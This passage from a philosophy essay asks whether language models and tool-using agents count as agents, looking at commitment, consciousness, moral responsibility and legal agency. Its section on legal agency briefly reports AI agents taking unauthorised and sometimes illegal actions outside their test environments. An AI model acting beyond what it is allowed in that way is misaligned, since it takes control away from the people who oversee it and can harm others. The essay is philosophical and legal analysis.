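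This second argument is weaker for an agent with tools. If such an agent records that a file is in a certain folder, tries to open it and gets an error, it can correct the record and search elsewhere. Its word for the file is therefore connected to the file as well as to other words. The agent also seems to have made a mistake, like the bird that pecks at a red bead, and unlike a thermometer, it corrects its mistake. Keshet would reply that the word still has no meaning for the agent itself, but it is hard to see what further evidence could settle that question.

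His main point is that a model has no commitments of its own. It may write in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and defend breaking them in another, without trying to reconcile the two. This is a good criticism of a model that starts each conversation afresh. A system that stores what it has said may be able to find and resolve such conflicts, but we would have to test whether it does.

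The word "commitment" can also mean two things. We could test for commitment in Bratman's sense by offering an AI agent a slightly better option halfway through a task, and later making the whole task pointless. A committed agent should usually ignore the first change and respond to the second. Keshet's sense is more demanding and includes regarding an action as one's own and being able to answer for it. A cat doesn't make commitments of this sort, but it still acts when it stalks a bird. So if Keshet's argument succeeds, it shows that language models are not morally responsible, as he intended, but not that they can't act.

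### Does an agent have to be conscious?

Dung and List both define agency without mentioning consciousness, partly so that the difficult question of what counts as an agent doesn't depend on the difficult question of what is conscious. If agency required consciousness, we would have to settle whether spiders are conscious before we could say whether they act when they walk. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give the example of meeting advanced aliens. We could learn from the aliens' behaviour that they had beliefs and desires, while remaining unsure whether they were conscious.

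Someone could object that our beliefs and desires belong to us, and not just to parts of our brains, because we can become conscious of them. Otherwise, the motor system's calculations for aiming a hand might count as the person's own reasons. Dung takes this problem seriously, but suggests that a system could own its reasons by reflecting on them and accepting or rejecting them, which may not require experience. Even less may be enough for simple action, as in the case of a macaque whose executive system coordinates its search for berries.

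Few experts think that current AI systems are conscious. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2020 survey in which about 3% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that the systems of the time were conscious, while 82% rejected it or leaned against it. In a later survey, AI researchers typically gave a 1% chance that a system with experiences existed in 2024, a 25% chance that one would exist by 2034, and a 70% chance that one would exist by 2100.

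Consciousness may depend on agency. According to Freire and colleagues, Chalmers counts the lack of unified agency among the obstacles to consciousness in language models. If he is right, better evidence that a machine is a single agent would remove one reason to doubt that it is conscious.

### Agency without moral responsibility

A dog that steals a sausage is acting, but we don't hold it morally responsible. List explains that responsibility also requires the capacity to think about right and wrong, which animals largely lack. Freire and colleagues distinguish this *moral agency* from *moral competence*, the ability to make suitable moral judgements, and from *moral status*, which a being has if we owe it consideration for its own sake. A model could give excellent moral advice without being to blame for anything, and a newborn has moral status but can't give advice.

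Sripada argues that a reinforcement learner can deliberate, plan and choose, and still not be responsible. Suppose its designers reward it only for reaching cheese, never for reaching grapes. It may go to the grapes by accident, but if it knows where everything is and makes no mistakes, it will always go to the cheese. Learning won't change this, because the reward is its measure of whether it has learned anything. Letting it choose its own reward doesn't help either, since it would need a higher standard for choosing, and the designers would have to supply that too. Sripada concludes that we shouldn't blame a learner with a bad reward, because it can't knowingly and competently do good instead.

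He adds that humans may be reinforcement learners too, with rewards that evolution supplied, in which case nobody is truly responsible for anything. The argument therefore doesn't establish a difference between people and machines. It also counts pursuing anything other than the original reward as a mistake. Someone who thinks that people can be responsible without having chosen their deepest aims will not accept that having an unchosen reward removes responsibility.

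The law can treat something as an agent without settling whether it meets these criteria. Fourie points out that a company can sign contracts and face lawsuits in its own name, and that legal duties generally concern what someone does rather than why. The law also recognises degrees of agency: children have legal rights but can't normally make binding contracts. The question has become practical because AI agents have recently taken unauthorised and sometimes illegal actions outside their test environments. Fourie reports that nobody has yet attributed those actions to a particular company or developer. Keshet would leave responsibility with the people and institutions who design, deploy and use the systems. Even so, the system may have performed the action, just as a dog's owner can be to blame when the dog bites someone.

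### Facts and criteria

Luciano Floridi describes language models as agents without intelligence. Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, doubts that they are agents, and would call something an agent only if things can be "up to" it. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, use "agency" for a capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents, which they contrast with passive AI systems. These writers differ mainly about what should count as an agent, so they could all accept the same description of how a particular model works.

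The dispute over Smallville is largely of this kind. Barandiaran and Almendros say that if minds are systems that draw inferences from representations, it is difficult to deny that systems like ChatGPT are agents, but they reject that view of the mind. A complete record of how the resident planned the party would probably not change their conclusion, since the resident's existence never depended on anything it did.

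Other disagreements are about facts. Developers know whether they rewarded a model for its own answers. Experiments can show whether an agent's plan constrains what it does an hour later, and whether the reasons it writes down affect its choice. Freire and colleagues find no strong evidence that AI systems have the kinds of agency and intentionality that people sometimes attribute to them, but such results could provide it. If an agent's notes about a promised refund did not affect what it did, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would have no reason to say the notes recorded a desire to pay it.
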